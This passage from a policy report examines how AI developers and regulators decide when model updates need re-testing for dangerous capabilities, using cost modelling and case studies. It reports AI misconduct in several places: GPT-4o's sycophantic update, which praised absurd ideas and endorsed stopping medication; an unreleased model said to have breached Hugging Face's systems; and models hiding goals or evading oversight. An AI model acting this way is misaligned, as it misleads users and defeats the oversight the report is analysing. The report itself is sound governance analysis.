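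OpenAI's rule for updates is circular, because someone must test an update to know that it has gained an unexpected amount of capability. Under a footnote, models fine-tuned from one below the "High" danger threshold, or distilled from it (trained on its outputs), will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. For a data refresh, that reason would have to come from knowing what was in the data.

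Google DeepMind partly solves this by checking for a material change each time it completes a post-training run. It considers the model's origin, its size and modality (whether it handles text, images or sound), and its scores on general benchmarks. If it finds such a change, the company may run light versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities, and then decides whether a full assessment is necessary. It compares the new version with the last one that received a full assessment, so a series of small gains cannot go unnoticed just because each one was small.

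The weakness is that the general benchmarks come first. A model that had learned a lot about one hazardous branch of biology might score almost the same as before on them and never reach the biology tests. Running the automated biology and cyber tests on every version would avoid this. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, supports several changes in the framework's new version but criticises its continued reliance on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

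The EU code lets a developer skip testing by independent outside evaluators if it can show that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks have already been found acceptable. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference between the models that could foreseeably raise the risk. This sensibly avoids repeating work, but a new skill that the benchmarks do not cover would leave the scores unchanged, and a developer who has not studied the new data has no reason to foresee the skill.

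Similarity to an earlier model is also a weaker argument when models change quickly. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) argues that Mythos Preview is unlikely to have dangerous hidden goals partly because its predecessors showed no sign of them. It gives this argument less weight than before because the jump in capability from the previous model was unusually large. It also acknowledges that corrupted training data could substantially change a model's dispositions even if successive models were otherwise alike.

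California lets each large developer decide when a model has changed enough to require a new report. The developer must explain how it decides this as part of a published framework, which the law then requires it to follow. Its criteria could include large changes in the training data, but the law does not require them to. The American voluntary framework is even harder to assess because the administration was refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information.

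Rules tied to public release can also apply too late. Axios reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, covers internally deployed models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. A version can improve without a release, as AISI found with the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview.

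### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer may test an update and still not act on what the testers notice. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, without changing the model's name. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. It also validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions.

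OpenAI explained in a post of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

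Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, although they did not identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy internally for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company gave more weight to the test and trial results than to the testers' concerns and released the version, a decision it later called wrong.

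Within days, users exposed the problem by posting screenshots of ChatGPT praising absurd business ideas and congratulating people on stopping their medication. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the model had become too sycophantic. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

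OpenAI then changed its release process. It said behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the measurements looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, trials with volunteers before some releases, and announcements of small updates as well as large ones. OpenAI had expected the effects of this update to be subtle, so it had not announced it properly.

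This was a change in disposition caused by post-training. The earlier version could also have flattered people if asked. The update included "fresher data", but OpenAI attributes the change mainly to the rewards. The case is a well-documented failure of release checks. The user trial was a poor safeguard because, like the new reward, it mostly measured whether people liked the answers. Any tendency to win approval by flattery would have improved both results. The testers provided independent evidence, but OpenAI had no rule requiring it to take their doubts into account.

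The framework for dangerous capabilities would not have helped. Its current version, which OpenAI had published ten days earlier, no longer tracked persuasion. A dangerous skill would also be harder for the public to spot than flattery. Millions of people saw the flattery in ordinary conversations, but someone who finds that a new version of a model writes better attack code may keep quiet.

### Screening first, full tests second

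Testing every update in full would be safer, but it is expensive, and rushing makes the tests worse. In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that in 2024 it finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The company used the extra days to improve its elicitation, but some of its tests still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

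The usual compromise is to run light tests on every version and full tests only on those that the light tests flag. In OpenAI's framework, the first stage is "Scalable Evaluations", which are automated tests with thresholds set in advance. The second stage, "Deep Dives", can include attempts by experts to misuse the model, laboratory studies and assessments by outsiders. Google DeepMind's sequence of checks follows the same principle. Under the EU code, developers are to run lighter tests at points they define, for example by time or training compute.

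OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows the two stages in practice. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reported that after a few days of internal tests and based on expert opinions, the company could not rule out the "Critical" level, the highest in its framework. After gathering more evidence, OpenAI concluded on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that the model did meet that level. But Astra was a major new model with large gains in a field that OpenAI was watching, and screening is much harder when a minor update acquires a rare skill.

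In an invented example of this trade-off, a developer makes 100 updates a year, 2 of which have a dangerous new skill. A full test costs $500,000, misses 5% of dangerous updates and wrongly holds back 2% of ordinary ones. Screening costs $5,000, misses 20% of dangerous updates and wrongly flags 10% of ordinary ones. If the developer screens every update and fully tests only the flagged ones, screening flags 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 dangerous updates and 98 × 0.1 = 9.8 ordinary ones, so the developer runs about 11 full tests. If the two stages' errors are independent, the full tests confirm 1.6 × 0.95 = 1.52 of the dangerous updates.

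| Scheme | Full tests a year | Cost a year | Dangerous updates caught, out of 2 | Ordinary updates held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tests on everything | 100 | $50.0 million | 1.90 | 2.0 |
| Screening only | 0 | $0.5 million | 1.60 | 9.8 |
| Screening, then full tests | 11.4 | $6.2 million | 1.52 | 0.2 |
| More sensitive screening, then full tests | 31.2 | $16.1 million | 1.71 | 0.6 |

The last row assumes the developer lowers the alarm level, so screening misses only 10% of dangerous updates but raises a false alarm for 30% of ordinary ones. With the original alarm level, the two-stage scheme costs about an eighth as much as testing everything but lets through nearly five times as many dangerous updates (0.48 a year instead of 0.10).

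The developer can find some of the skills that screening misses by also running a full test on the current version every six months, whatever the screening shows. New versions usually keep the skills of earlier ones, so a missed skill should still be there at the next full test. Two full tests a year would cost $1 million and find 95% of the missed skills, on average about three months after release.

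The biggest uncertainty is the 20% miss rate, because the misses would not be spread evenly. Suppose six out of ten dangerous updates are broadly more capable, and screening catches them all. The other four each have one narrow new skill, and screening catches two. The overall miss rate is still 20%, but screening misses half of the narrow skills. It misses every skill that none of its questions test. Abilities from a data refresh may often be narrow, as chess was.

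A developer that counts its training text by source could therefore use those counts as a further trigger for testing. If text on laboratory methods had grown sharply since the last full assessment, the developer would run the full biology tests on the new version, whatever its screening scores. It could run the other tests only if there were an alarm.

The developer also needs to measure how often the screening misses a dangerous update, but real cases are too rare for that. With two dangerous updates a year, it would take decades to distinguish a miss rate of 20% from one of 40%. Testing the screening on copies of a model that have been trained in known narrow skills, as suggested earlier for regression suites, would be quicker.

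### Models that nobody can recall

Discovering a skill three months late is a problem with any model, but it is worse if the developer has published the model's weights. A developer that still controls the model can restore the old version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or block certain requests while it investigates. Once the weights are published, the developer can take down its own copy but not the copies other people have downloaded, and those people can remove the model's safeguards and train it further.

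Late discoveries are likely with open models because people keep finding new ways to use them. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, and roughly half a year later Gandhi and colleagues showed how much more one of its small models could gain from reinforcement learning than a Llama model of the same size. The weights had not changed in the meantime. OpenAI's framework describes any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may later do. The developer of a closed model can repeat the tests as methods improve and respond to the results, whereas later tests of an open model can only be used to warn people about what is already in circulation.

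Tests before an open release should therefore include the training that a determined attacker might do. OpenAI's framework treats the release of weights as a change that can require a new assessment, and it suggests fine-tuning the model as part of the tests. Before releasing its open GPT-OSS models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version did not reach the High level. Such a test could still miss a skill in a field that nobody thought to test.

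There is also less reason to rely on cheap screening for open models, because developers publish weights far less often than they update a chatbot. At the invented costs above, fully testing four open releases a year would cost $2 million, a third of what the two-stage scheme costs for 100 updates.

Someone who downloads an open model and continues its training on new data may create an ability that the original developer never had a chance to test. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, that person normally takes on a developer's duties only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original compute. The extra mathematics training for Qwen2.5-Math used about 6% of the original compute.
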